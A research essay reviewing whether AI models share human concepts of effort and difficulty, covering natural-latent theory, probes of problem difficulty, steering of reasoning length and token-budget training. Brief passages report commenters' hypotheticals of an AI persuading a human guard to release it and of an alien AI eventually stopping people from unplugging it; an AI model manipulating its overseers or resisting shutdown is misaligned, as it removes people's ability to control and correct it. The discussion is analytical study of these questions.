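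In the coin example, no run of 1,000 flips reveals the tenth decimal place of the bias, so Bob's exact bias fails strict redundancy even though both runs give much the same estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a variable meets a looser condition of this kind, some other variable meets the strict one, but other researchers found an invalid step. A new proof followed in 2026, and a computer checked every step. It allows the strict variable a total error up to 1,771 times that of the looser one. Further work reduced the factor to 96, and the true value may be close to 2. If the looser variable has an error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows almost 18 bits of error, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept, while a factor of 2 allows only 0.02 bits.

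### Can two minds share a concept of effort?

The theorem requires a pair of observations that both minds predict. This is easy to arrange for a coin, but how easy it is for effort depends on whose effort is meant.

Suppose Ann's diary is split into two halves. In both, she complains about forms, puts off her tax return and misses the deadline. Either half is enough to tell that Ann finds paperwork exhausting. Once a reader knows this, the first half helps less in predicting the second. So "Ann finds paperwork exhausting" is roughly a natural latent, though with much larger errors than in the coin example. Splitting the diary into two large pieces helps, just as Wentworth and Lorell expect better error bounds for a die when they group 1,000 rolls into two sets of 500.

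Language models train on a lot of writing like Ann's diary, so they have reason to learn human effort as a fact about people. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* made a similar point about aliens. He thought he could learn to predict what an alien species found easy to understand without using any of the machinery he uses to reflect on himself. He also asked whether an AI without a concept of "easy to understand" would be bad at persuading a human guard to release it, since it might choose arguments too complex for people to follow. If so, the concept would be useful even to an AI that wanted to harm people.

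How much text it takes to learn a concept depends on what the learner already knows. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a few examples are usually enough to teach someone what an avocado is, even if they have never seen one, because they already know about similar things. Explaining a horse to a culture that has never had horses takes a long description of its anatomy and behaviour. Effort may be like the horse for a language model, which has never felt strain but has an extremely long description of effort in its training text.

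When Ann applies the concept to herself, she decides when to stop work partly by a feeling of strain. The model doesn't receive that feeling, and she doesn't observe the model's activations. If neither predicts the other's internal signals, there is no shared pair of observations, so the theorem can't guarantee that Ann's concept of her own effort matches anything the model uses to manage its own work.

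That doesn't show that the two differ. Both might weigh the benefit of further work against a limited resource, and similar problems can lead to similar solutions. But this argument relies on what the concept is used for, so it might only show that both minds take some limited resource into account, and the resource could be different for each. People could still learn the model's version from outside. If a researcher and a model both predict which problems the model will fail, the theorem could apply to "hard for this model" as it does to Ann's paperwork.

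### What do networks have in common?

Researchers can compare two networks by looking at which things each network represents as similar. They can't match the activations number by number, because the same information may be arranged quite differently in each network. Suppose two networks process pictures of the same 1,000 objects. For each object, a researcher lists the ten others with the closest activations in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. Chance would give an average overlap of about 0.1 objects. If the average is six, the networks group the objects in much the same way.

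In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. On this view, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog both reflect the same underlying events, so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text should develop similar internal structure.

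Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence of convergence, along with the success of model merging, in which engineers combine several networks into one that still works. Merging is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks usually began as copies of one original, so they shared much of their structure from the start.

A more general objection is that today's networks resemble one another because they learn from similar material. Photographs, captions and books come from people, who chose what to record and built the instruments that recorded it. Defenders of convergence reply that a network could also learn from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, and that a shared source would not easily explain agreement across such varied data. Critics answer that human theories and instruments shaped those data too. They add that physics uses different descriptions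 at different scales, and that these don't always fit together.

If the critics are right, we have reason to expect a network that learns from human writing and photographs to pick up human categories, whether or not those categories are built into reality. That would help anyone trying to read human concepts in today's models. But this explanation gives less reason to expect a match in a future system that learns mainly from its own experiments, or from practice at tasks that people don't do.

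The evidence for shared concepts is stronger for simple features than for complicated ones. Many vision networks develop detectors for edges and curves, which are efficient ways to describe almost any picture, but those networks may still differ on which images count as dogs. Researchers may also overestimate the similarity because they notice the features they recognize. Some units respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, a combination that is much harder to compare across networks.

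Networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people. *Asking without Telling* (2020) tested agreement with people in BERT and ELMo, two early language models. It used a probe that answers a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, but must first sort the text into one of several unlabelled subclasses. Researchers can then compare those subclasses with categories that people have drawn up.

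Some of the subclasses the method found matched human categories. For names, it recovered the distinction between people and other things. But it also separated large numbers from small ones and divided some grammatical roles more finely than the human labels did. These categories have different boundaries from ours, but a person can easily understand them. As with other probes, the results may partly reflect the probe's design, and the researchers left open how much.

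### Would a better predictor need different concepts?

One critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis expects powerful AIs to understand people very well but not think as they do. An AI that makes far fewer prediction errors than humans may need a different picture of the world. The critic compares this to an adult listening to a four-year-old who divides everyone into Good people and Evil people. The child thinks the government does bad things because it contains too many Evil people, who should be replaced with Good ones. The adult can follow this reasoning without using it to think about politics.

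The critic also expects powerful AIs to end up modelling the world in ways that are similar to each other but unlike ours. The critic therefore accepts much of what Wentworth says about convergence but rejects the claim that minds converge on human concepts.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations in question. A person and a much better predictor will disagree on many subjects, but the theorem can still apply where they agree. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to changes of scientific theory. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and its concepts were natural latents over them, any new theory that fully explains the connection between those parts must determine the old concepts. General relativity can determine the concepts of Newtonian gravity in this way.

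Concepts can also change a lot and remain translatable. Hu gives the example of Greek astronomers, who had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before they recognized both as the planet we call Venus. Someone who knows they are the same planet can still say what the earlier astronomers meant by "the morning star".

The critic's case is stronger for willpower than for Venus. The fuel theory did badly in large replications, so an AI that predicts people well shouldn't make the same predictions as a person who relies on it, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee that their concepts match. The AI might represent the fuel theory as something people believe, and use something closer to opportunity cost to predict when they will give up. Lucius Bushnaq's analogy in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* suggests why it would need both. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem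 helps you predict the mistakes that students will make on it.

### Could a machine's concepts be completely untranslatable?

David Jilk argues that a totally alien AI would be slow to become powerful or dangerous, because it couldn't learn from human books. It would have to rediscover science slowly, it would be bad at manipulating people, and it wouldn't know that they could be a threat to it. Jilk suggests that decades or even centuries might pass before it could stop anyone from unplugging it.

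This argument works against an AI that shares no concepts with people. It is weaker against one that shares some, because understanding human science may not lead to understanding human values as easily as Jilk expects. For example, a system could learn everything in a physics textbook about electrons and still have a poor grasp of why the author kept putting off writing the last chapter.

Language models make total alienness even harder to believe, because they have to produce human text. One commenter argued that to predict the next word of a philosopher's book, the quantum-field AI would have to simulate the philosopher and read the word out of the simulation. It would do this so often in training that it would become very good at it. Another commenter replied that training only penalizes wrong words, so it doesn't determine how the AI gets from quantum fields to words, or what the AI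 will do when there is no human text to check against. A model's fluency is therefore good evidence that it has some translation into human terms, but poor evidence that it thinks in them.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that the idea of a completely untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense. To interpret a stranger's speech, you have to assume that most of their beliefs are true and work out what their words mean from there. If you could never translate any of it this way, you would have no reason to think the noises were a language or expressed concepts. Davidson also saw a problem with the idea of partly different schemes. If a stranger calls a task easy and you call it hard, you may mean different things by "easy", or you may mean the same thing and disagree about the task, and their speech alone may not show which.

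One reply is that a failure to translate may be due to the translator. A small child can't express a physicist's concept of entropy, but the physicist still has it. Another is that Davidson's interpreter has only speech and behaviour to go on, while a researcher can also examine and change a model's activations. Suppose a model calls a task easy and a person calls it hard. Researchers might find a direction in the activations that tracks the model's failure rate, and find that changing it alters both how long the model works and whether it says "easy". That would be evidence that the model's word refers to its own chance of success. The disagreement would then be at least partly about meaning, since the person was talking about strain.

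## Do language models track what is hard for people or what is hard for them?

Yudkowsky gave "easy to understand" as an example of a concept that an AI might lack. Researchers have come fairly close to testing this by using probes to read how hard a maths problem is from a language model's activations before it starts to answer. Solving a problem is closely related to understanding something, though not quite the same.

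"Hard" can mean hard for students or hard for the model. Yudkowsky's doubts apply mainly to the second meaning, because what is hard for a model depends on how it works.

Competition organisers publish the share of students who solve each problem, but contests attract students of very different ability, so these shares aren't directly comparable. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of the solvers and the difficulty of the problems together. It assumes that the chance of a right answer rises with the gap between the two. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used the formula

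$$P(\text{correct})=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where θ is the solver's ability, $b$ is the problem's difficulty and $c$ is the chance of guessing right. On a question with five options, $c$ is 0.2, so a student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance. If the problem is one unit harder, the chance drops to about 42%. Ding and colleagues then rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. A question about two people frosting cupcakes at different speeds came out at 0.13, and one about fitting different integers into a 16 × 16 table came out at 0.78.

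Model difficulty is simpler to estimate. Researchers run the model on the same problem several times and count how often it fails:

$$\text{model difficulty}=\frac{\text{failed attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

### Different labels on different problems

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models. They sampled 500 problems from each maths dataset, trained on four fifths of them and tested on the rest, rotating until they had tested on every problem. They scored each probe by its rank correlation with the difficulty labels, which is 1 if the probe puts the problems in the right order and around 0 if it does no better than chance.

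The best probe reached about 0.88 on competition maths, where the labels came from students' results. The best probe reached only 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, where the labels came from the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode what people find hard much better than what language models find hard.

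The comparison is hard to interpret because the problems differ as well as the labels. Competition problems range from simple sums to questions that defeat very strong students, while school arithmetic problems are much more alike and so may be harder to rank with either set of labels. The leaderboard labels also measure difficulty for other models, not for the probed model. They partly measure difficulty for people too, since people asked by Ding and colleagues which of two GSM8K problems was harder mostly gave answers that agreed with the labels.

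The same problem affects a training experiment by Lugoloobi and Russell. They trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by rewarding correct answers, and its accuracy on a standard test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for student difficulty held steady or improved during training, while probes for leaderboard difficulty lost up to half their performance in the early and middle layers. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that training overwrites a noisy signal. But the model may also have less in common with the leaderboard models as it improves. Memory constraints limited the researchers to tracking one run.

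### The same problems for both

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed the main confound by using the same competition problems for both kinds of difficulty. They tested two Qwen maths models and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI that users can set to low, medium or high reasoning. For comparison, they also trained a simple predictor that saw only which words the problem contained. The rank correlations were:

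| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model difficulty, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model difficulty, words only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

So human difficulty is still easier to read than model difficulty when the problems are the same. But much of that success requires very little understanding, since predictions from the words alone reach 0.72 or more. For example, a problem about cupcakes is probably easier than one about remainders after division by 57. In the earlier study by Lugoloobi and Russell, a probe on a model with only half a billion parameters reached 0.84, though such a small model probably can't solve most of these problems.

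In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how much their probes relied on clues of this kind. They used mostly advanced maths problems with difficulty ratings that they attribute to human annotators. In three models, the probe's rank correlation with the ratings was between 0.82 and 0.87. It fell to 0.10, 0.29 and 0.43 after they controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. This is a strict test because topic is part of what makes a problem hard, but a high correlation may still mostly show that the model recognizes the topic.

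Newer studies use stricter checks. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), for example, tests each probe on a type of task left out of its training data, so the probe can't succeed just by identifying the task. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) fits difficulty probes only after removing the effect of answer length.

The table compares ratings averaged over many students with each model's own failures, so it doesn't show that the models represent students better than they represent themselves. Individual students' slips and blind spots mostly cancel out in the average, but a model's failure rate includes all of its own. A teacher who could accurately rank problems by difficulty for a whole year group would do worse at predicting which ones a particular student gets wrong, so a fairer comparison would be with a single student.

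The model-difficulty probe captures information that human ratings lack. Lugoloobi and colleagues used both to predict whether GPT-OSS's most common answer in five attempts would be wrong, and the probe did better at every reasoning setting. It couldn't have done so if it had only picked up human difficulty. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

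But this doesn't show that the model represents its own chance of failure. Suppose GPT-OSS is bad at geometry. The probe can learn this from its training labels, and then it only needs to detect geometry in the activations to predict failure. The link between geometry and failure would be in the probe, and the model might have no corresponding concept.

### How much of the weak result is noise?

The correlation for GPT-OSS's own difficulty falls from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning increases. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that extended reasoning makes the model's success harder to predict from its activations before it answers. That is plausible, since the model then does more of its reasoning after the researchers record the activations. But the way they measured success would produce some of this fall anyway.

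They ran GPT-OSS only five times on each problem. If its true success rate on a problem is $p$, the standard error of a rate from $n$ attempts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{5}}\approx0.13$$

for a true rate of 0.9. A problem with that rate gets five correct answers out of five 59% of the time, and a problem with a rate of 0.98 does so 90% of the time. The data will often fail to show which of the two is harder for the model, so a probe that ranked them correctly would get no credit for it.

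High success also causes ties. GPT-OSS solved 60.3% of the competition problems at low reasoning and 83.7% at high reasoning. Take the extreme case where the model either always solves a problem or always fails it, and let $q$ be the share that it solves. Even a probe that ranked every solved problem above every failed one could only reach a rank correlation of

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

because it has to put the solved problems in some order, while the data treat them all as equal. This limit is 0.85 at low reasoning and 0.64 at high reasoning. A probe that stayed equally good at telling successes from failures would therefore drop from 0.58 to about 0.44. The real data are less extreme, because the model solves some problems on two or three attempts out of five, so this is only a rough estimate. But it suggests that a large part of the fall to 0.40 could come from the ties. The words-only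 predictor also got worse, which fits the idea that the success rates themselves became harder to predict.

A measure that avoids the problem of ties is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-OSS's most common answer on the competition problems, this chance fell from 0.79 at low reasoning to 0.69 at high, so some of the decline may be real. On MATH, another collection of problems, it stayed at about 0.85.

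Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that this measure fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on average across three maths datasets. Most of that drop comes from a test with 30 problems. GPT-OSS got only two of them wrong at high reasoning, so the result there depends almost entirely on where the probe ranked those two.

Noise from too few attempts can't explain the gap for the Qwen models. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran them 50 times on each problem, so the standard error is about 0.04 when the true success rate is 0.9. Their probes still scored only 0.64 for model difficulty, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for human difficulty.

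### Longer answers to problems that people find hard

The length of a model's chain of thought shows how much work it does. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS wrote more tokens on problems that students found harder, and that this relationship grew stronger at higher reasoning settings. They report that the relationship held even for problems the model reliably solved.

If that's right, the model doesn't adjust how much it reasons to its own chance of failure, which might be wasteful. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of the reasoning affected accuracy mainly on problems a model could sometimes solve, and made little difference on those that were easy for it or that it could hardly ever solve. A model that sorted problems by its own chance of success could save its tokens for the ones it sometimes solves.

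However, GPT-OSS's answers also got shorter as its success rate rose. Longer answers go with both human difficulty and the model's own failures, and Lugoloobi and colleagues plot each relationship on its own. To separate the two factors, you'd have to compare problems that the model solves equally often but students find some harder than others.

There is also a simpler explanation, which is that harder problems have more steps. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two, both for a person and for a model that writes out its working. The length of the answer would then follow human difficulty even if the model had no representation of difficulty at all. (Whether models plan the length in advance is a separate question.)

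Related research compares the length of a model's reasoning with how long people take. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the two were correlated in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on seven kinds of task. The correlation averaged 0.57 across problems of the same kind and was 0.97 across kinds of task. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the comparison on six kinds of task with two sizes of GPT-OSS. They found correlations from 0.24 to 0.91, which hardly changed with the reasoning setting.

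That seems to conflict with Lugoloobi and colleagues, who found a stronger relationship at higher settings. But Hu and Wang used easier tasks, and on arithmetic the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, though they leaned towards no effect.

Critics of de Varda and colleagues pointed out that reasoning models write long answers even to "2 + 2", and argued that the length may be a habit of verbosity picked up in training. Hu and Wang tested this with pairs of arithmetic problems, one more complex than the other, and the models wrote more on the complex one in 47 of 48 comparisons. People are slower on sums that involve carrying, but clearly so only when the sums are in digits rather than words. The larger GPT-OSS model showed the same pattern, which general verbosity doesn't explain well. The number of steps explains the effect of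 carrying, but it doesn't obviously explain why the effect is weaker in words.

Hu and Wang also cite evidence that the match with human response times comes from practice at solving problems. When developers trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one, the smaller models still wrote long answers, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

None of this implies that the model and the person work in the same way. Another critic pointed out that the behaviour of a bird and a car could be correlated without similar mechanisms. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compares people and reasoning models on content moderation dilemmas, also acknowledges this limit.

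### Turning difficulty up and down

Lugoloobi and Russell tested more directly whether a model uses difficulty by steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the direction their probe had found for human difficulty. Steering towards "hard" made its answers longer and mostly less accurate, while steering towards "easy" made them shorter and more accurate and led the model to write more Python code.

The longer answers are consistent with the model using this direction to decide how long to work, but some of the extra length was just repetition. In one example, the model repeated a meaningless word until it reached its length limit, both without steering and when steered towards "hard". When steered towards "easy", it wrote some code and got the right answer. So the direction may have more to do with repetition than with difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with random directions, and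 they acknowledge that the effect may be specific to this model.

Lee and colleagues intervened on attention heads, the parallel parts that make up each attention step. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they identified the four heads that responded most to easy problems and the four that responded most to hard ones. To make problems register as harder, they cut the output of the "easy" heads to a tenth and doubled the output of the "hard" heads. For problems rated 3, the probe's estimate rose from 2.7 to 3.8.

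This is close to circular, because Lee and colleagues had used the same probe to choose the heads. They therefore ran another test with a probe trained on separate data. When they tried to make problems register as easier in Qwen, changing the chosen heads lowered the new probe's difficulty estimate by 0.135, but changing random heads lowered it by 0.370. In a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the chosen heads had the larger effect, lowering the estimate by 0.653, compared with 0.073 for random heads. In Meta's Llama, trying to make problems register as harder changed the estimate by 0.003.

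The effects on behaviour were also mixed. In the first test on Qwen, making problems register as harder shortened its answers, by about 15% for problems rated 3. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model giving up early. In later tests, the same kind of intervention made Llama's answers 267 tokens longer on average than with no intervention, but made the DeepSeek-trained model's answers 101 tokens shorter than intervening on comparable heads did. The chosen heads do affect length, but if a harder problem can make a model either work longer or give up, almost any change in length would be consistent with the heads tracking difficulty. Researchers would have to predict the direction for each model in advance.

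Even when asked directly about human difficulty, models seem to make poor use of the information that probes find. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that language models often misrank questions by how hard they are for students, and that advanced models overestimate what students can do. The models' estimates agree with each other more than with the students' results, and larger models aren't reliably better.

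For Yudkowsky's example, these results make it less likely that today's models have nothing corresponding to "easy", since the models have information about what people find hard and at least some information that predicts their own failures. But neither result yet meets the standard for a concept, because the steering experiments don't show that the models use difficulty as such. A better experiment would use problems for which the two kinds of difficulty differ, such as long calculations that students often get wrong and the model always gets right, and letter puzzles with the opposite pattern. Researchers could then steer along the human-difficulty and model-difficulty directions separately and see which one changes how long the model works and how often it checks its answer.

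## Do models represent how much computation a task will take?

A reasoning model has to stop reasoning at some point and write its answer, so something inside it affects how long it works. That mechanism could play the part that effort plays for people, but it could also stop the reasoning without representing how much computation the task takes. A model with a concept of effort should weigh the computation a task takes against the benefit, apply the concept to different kinds of task, and behave differently when its computation budget changes. In the same way, someone who understands what taxis cost will pay for one to catch a flight but not to buy milk, can apply the same thinking to train fares, and takes fewer taxis after a pay cut.

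### Predicting length from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model's activations, before it starts its chain of thought, contain information about how long that chain will be. They mainly studied the reasoning model QwQ-32B and four Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The problems came from the MATH dataset, which sorts them into five levels of difficulty.

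The researchers recorded the activation at the marker that opens the chain of thought. For each layer, they trained a probe on 90% of the problems to predict how many reasoning tokens would follow, then tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual lengths exceeded 0.8 across the models and was higher in later layers.

Sheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models plan the length in advance. But these models write more on harder problems, so a probe that only recognized a problem's difficulty or topic would also predict length fairly well. Similarly, a receptionist can often tell from a patient's complaint how long an appointment will take, even though nobody has planned its length.

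Sheng and colleagues also tested the probe on 100 general questions, with and without added text designed to make reasoning models overthink. The probe predicted longer reasoning when the text was added, although the underlying questions were the same. So it had detected something besides the difficulty of the question, possibly just the added text.

### Making the reasoning longer or shorter

To find out whether the models use this information, Sheng and colleagues needed a direction to steer along. They averaged the activations for each level of difficulty and subtracted the average for the easiest level:

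$$r_i=\text{mean}(h\mid\text{level }i)-\text{mean}(h\mid\text{level }1)$$

The four vectors, for levels 2 to 5, pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was about 0.99. Some similarity is expected because each vector is a difference from the same average, but it would be only about 0.5 if the averages for the five levels were scattered in unrelated directions. The vectors also grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the models wrote.

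The researchers then added the average of the four vectors to the activations, scaled by a factor between −0.2 and 0.2. On maths problems, subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy. Adding it lengthened the reasoning, and a moderate amount raised average accuracy on three maths datasets by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The answer that followed the reasoning stayed about the same length.

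The vector came from maths problems, but it also affected graduate-level science questions and a test of what a piece of code will do when it runs. These are some of the results, with the number of reasoning tokens followed by accuracy:

| Task and model | Strength −0.2 | No steering | Strength +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen 32B | 266 (17%) | 5,881 (56%) | 7,274 (54%) |
| Science, QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48%) | 8,088 (61%) | 9,863 (56%) |
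| Science, Qwen 14B | 886 (15%) | 6,366 (51%) | 5,137 (50%) |
| Code, Qwen 32B | 231 (52%) | 1,202 (80%) | 3,466 (86%) |
| Code, Qwen 1.5B | 1,972 (26%) | 4,682 (9%) | 10,482 (1%) |

This is decent evidence for a control on length that works across different kinds of task. One exception is that steering in either direction shortened the 14B model's reasoning about science. The smallest model did better on code when it wrote less, apparently because in long answers it stopped following the instructions or hit the length limit.

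The steering result from Sheng and colleagues is weaker evidence that the model plans how long it will reason, because they steered at every layer and every position. That could lengthen the reasoning just by making the model slightly more likely to continue at each step. If the model fixed the length at the start and kept to it, changing the activation at the opening marker should be enough to change the length. The vector also comes from a contrast between easy and hard problems, so it may represent difficulty, with longer reasoning as one of its effects.

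### The token that ends the reasoning

The chain of thought ends when the model produces a special end-of-thinking token. Subtracting the vector raised this token's logit, the raw score used to compute its probability, and adding the vector lowered it. The effect was much larger than on randomly chosen tokens or on the token that ends the whole text.

Sheng and colleagues argue that this is more than a simple stopping signal, because changing the score directly gave much worse results. When they multiplied it by 0.8, the 1.5B model wrote about 16,000 reasoning tokens, nearly the maximum, and almost never gave a correct answer. When they doubled it, the 7B model's reasoning fell from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the text after the end-of-thinking token grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, and accuracy dropped from 92% to 56%. The model seems to have kept working in the space meant for the answer.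 Sheng and colleagues conclude that planning causes the change in the score, rather than the reverse.

The 7B result suggests that a model's progress through its work normally affects when it stops. But multiplying the score is a crude test, because it changes high scores the most, and the score is often high just when the model is about to stop. Adding a fixed amount would be closer to what steering does. In the other four models, doubling the score changed the length of the reasoning by less than 4%.

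Sheng and colleagues also report that steering changes the scores of words that often introduce a second look at a problem, such as "Wait". The reported change for "Wait" was less than a millionth, too small to matter.

### How far along is the model?

A model could also control the length of its reasoning by tracking its progress. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes probes that predict which tenth of a chain of thought each point falls in. The predictions were close to the true position, though less accurate in long chains.

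A token count alone can't show how far along a chain of thought is, because token 2,000 may be halfway through one chain and the end of another. But the probe might be detecting the stage of the reasoning rather than an estimate of the remaining length. Someone reading a detective novel can tell that the end is near when the detective gathers the suspects in one room, even without knowing how many pages are left. *SyncThink* (2026) tracks the rank of the end-of-thinking token among all possible next tokens. The rank falls below 10,000th while the model restates the problem, then rises to around 1,000th as it finds an approach.

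*ROM* (2026) looks for the point where further reasoning becomes redundant. In 61 answers by Qwen3-8B, a probe of the model's activations distinguished the 20 tokens before this point from the 20 after it with 86% accuracy. A classifier given only the words reached 63%, and one given only the position did no better than chance. So the activations contained information that the useful work was finished, even though the model continued reasoning.

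Such overruns are common. In *DyCon* (2026), the correct answer typically first appeared about a third of the way through QwQ-32B's reasoning steps. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) estimates that models use 5 to 20 times more computation than they need on simple tasks, mostly because they keep checking and exploring.

Overlong reasoning is better evidence that training put little or no penalty on extra tokens than that these models can't represent how much computation a task will take. A first answer can't be confirmed without checking, and if training never penalized extra tokens, checking had no downside. A model could therefore represent how much computation a task needs and still use more.

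### Training a model to keep to a budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model both to answer correctly and to keep to a length stated in the prompt. A simple score for this purpose is

$$\text{score}=\text{correct}-\alpha\,|\text{tokens requested}-\text{tokens written}|$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose that α is 0.0003 and the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. But a correct answer of 200 tokens also loses points and scores 0.76. A model trained on this score learns to hit a target. If tokens were a cost, finishing early would be a good thing.

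The method let people trade accuracy against computation by changing the number in the prompt. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a later adaptation for a Korean model. Training used the exact-length version of the reward for about 300 steps and then, for about 100 steps, a version that treats the number as a maximum. The budgets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The second version comes closer to treating computation as something to conserve, because the model no longer has a reason to fill unused space.

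*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes a more recent approach, in which an agent works within a token budget. The prompt specifies that the agent's own reasoning and code count towards the budget, but the task description and replies from the environment don't. After each step, the agent reads how many tokens it just used and how many remain, and before the next step it has to state how many it will use. To follow these instructions, an agent has to distinguish tokens that count towards the budget from tokens that don't, which a target length doesn't require.

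Many current models also have a setting called "effort". *CLASHarness* (2026), a set of computer-use tasks, compares how much models reason at low, medium and high effort. Claude Opus 5 used 45, 184 and 553 reasoning tokens per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash used 3,945, 8,800 and 8,826, so its token use was practically the same at medium and high effort. Although the setting is named after a human concept, these results show only that an outside control changes the length of the reasoning.

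Models can therefore respond to a changed budget, at least after suitable training, but they may only have learned to match a number in the prompt.

### Estimating what is left to spend

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate how many more resources they would need to finish a task. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required several searches, software bugs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. The researchers first recorded each model doing a task without a budget. They then replayed the recording up to each step, told the model how much it had used, and asked for a range that would cover the rest. The model could also say the task was impossible. Asking afterwards kept the tokens used for estimating out of the total being estimated.

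The estimates were poor. In successful attempts at fixing software bugs, the estimated range contained the true figure 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7% for Qwen3-235B. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every kind of task. In failed runs, models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget.

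After training on worked examples from the box-pushing puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 25.5% to about 90% at predicting whether a run would succeed. Lin and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability. Estimating the amount of computation was harder, and even after further training with reinforcement learning, the model's ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Trained estimators kept only 17–36% of their reward when the researchers moved them to a different task.

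This is evidence, though not conclusive, that models lack a general concept of how much computation a task takes. A builder who can price a kitchen accurately may have no idea what it costs to repair a boat, but still understands cost. A model's stated estimate may also have little to do with what determines the length of its output.

The estimates were still useful. Ending a run as soon as the model called it impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6–4.2 percentage points. But the researchers devised that rule, and the models had worked on those tasks without a budget.

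### Shorter reasoning on the hardest puzzles

If a model did stop early on tasks that needed more computation than it had available, that would look much more like a concept of how much computation a task takes. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) seemed to find something similar in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple. They tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could gradually increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, so five disks take 31 and eight take 255.

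The models reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew, until their accuracy fell to almost zero. Around that size, their reasoning began to shorten, although they had mostly used far fewer than the 64,000 tokens available. The drop in reasoning length was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the failures on output limits. When someone else repeated the Tower of Hanoi test, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which is more than the limit. Several models could write a short program that solved the puzzle for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. He also noted that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river in a small boat, had no solution.

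Output limits can explain failure at 13 disks, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, and the full solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models may misjudge how much room they have. In a revised version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, models usually make their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. A model that was only saving space should get its opening moves right and then stop. The revision also omits the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the impossible river crossings.

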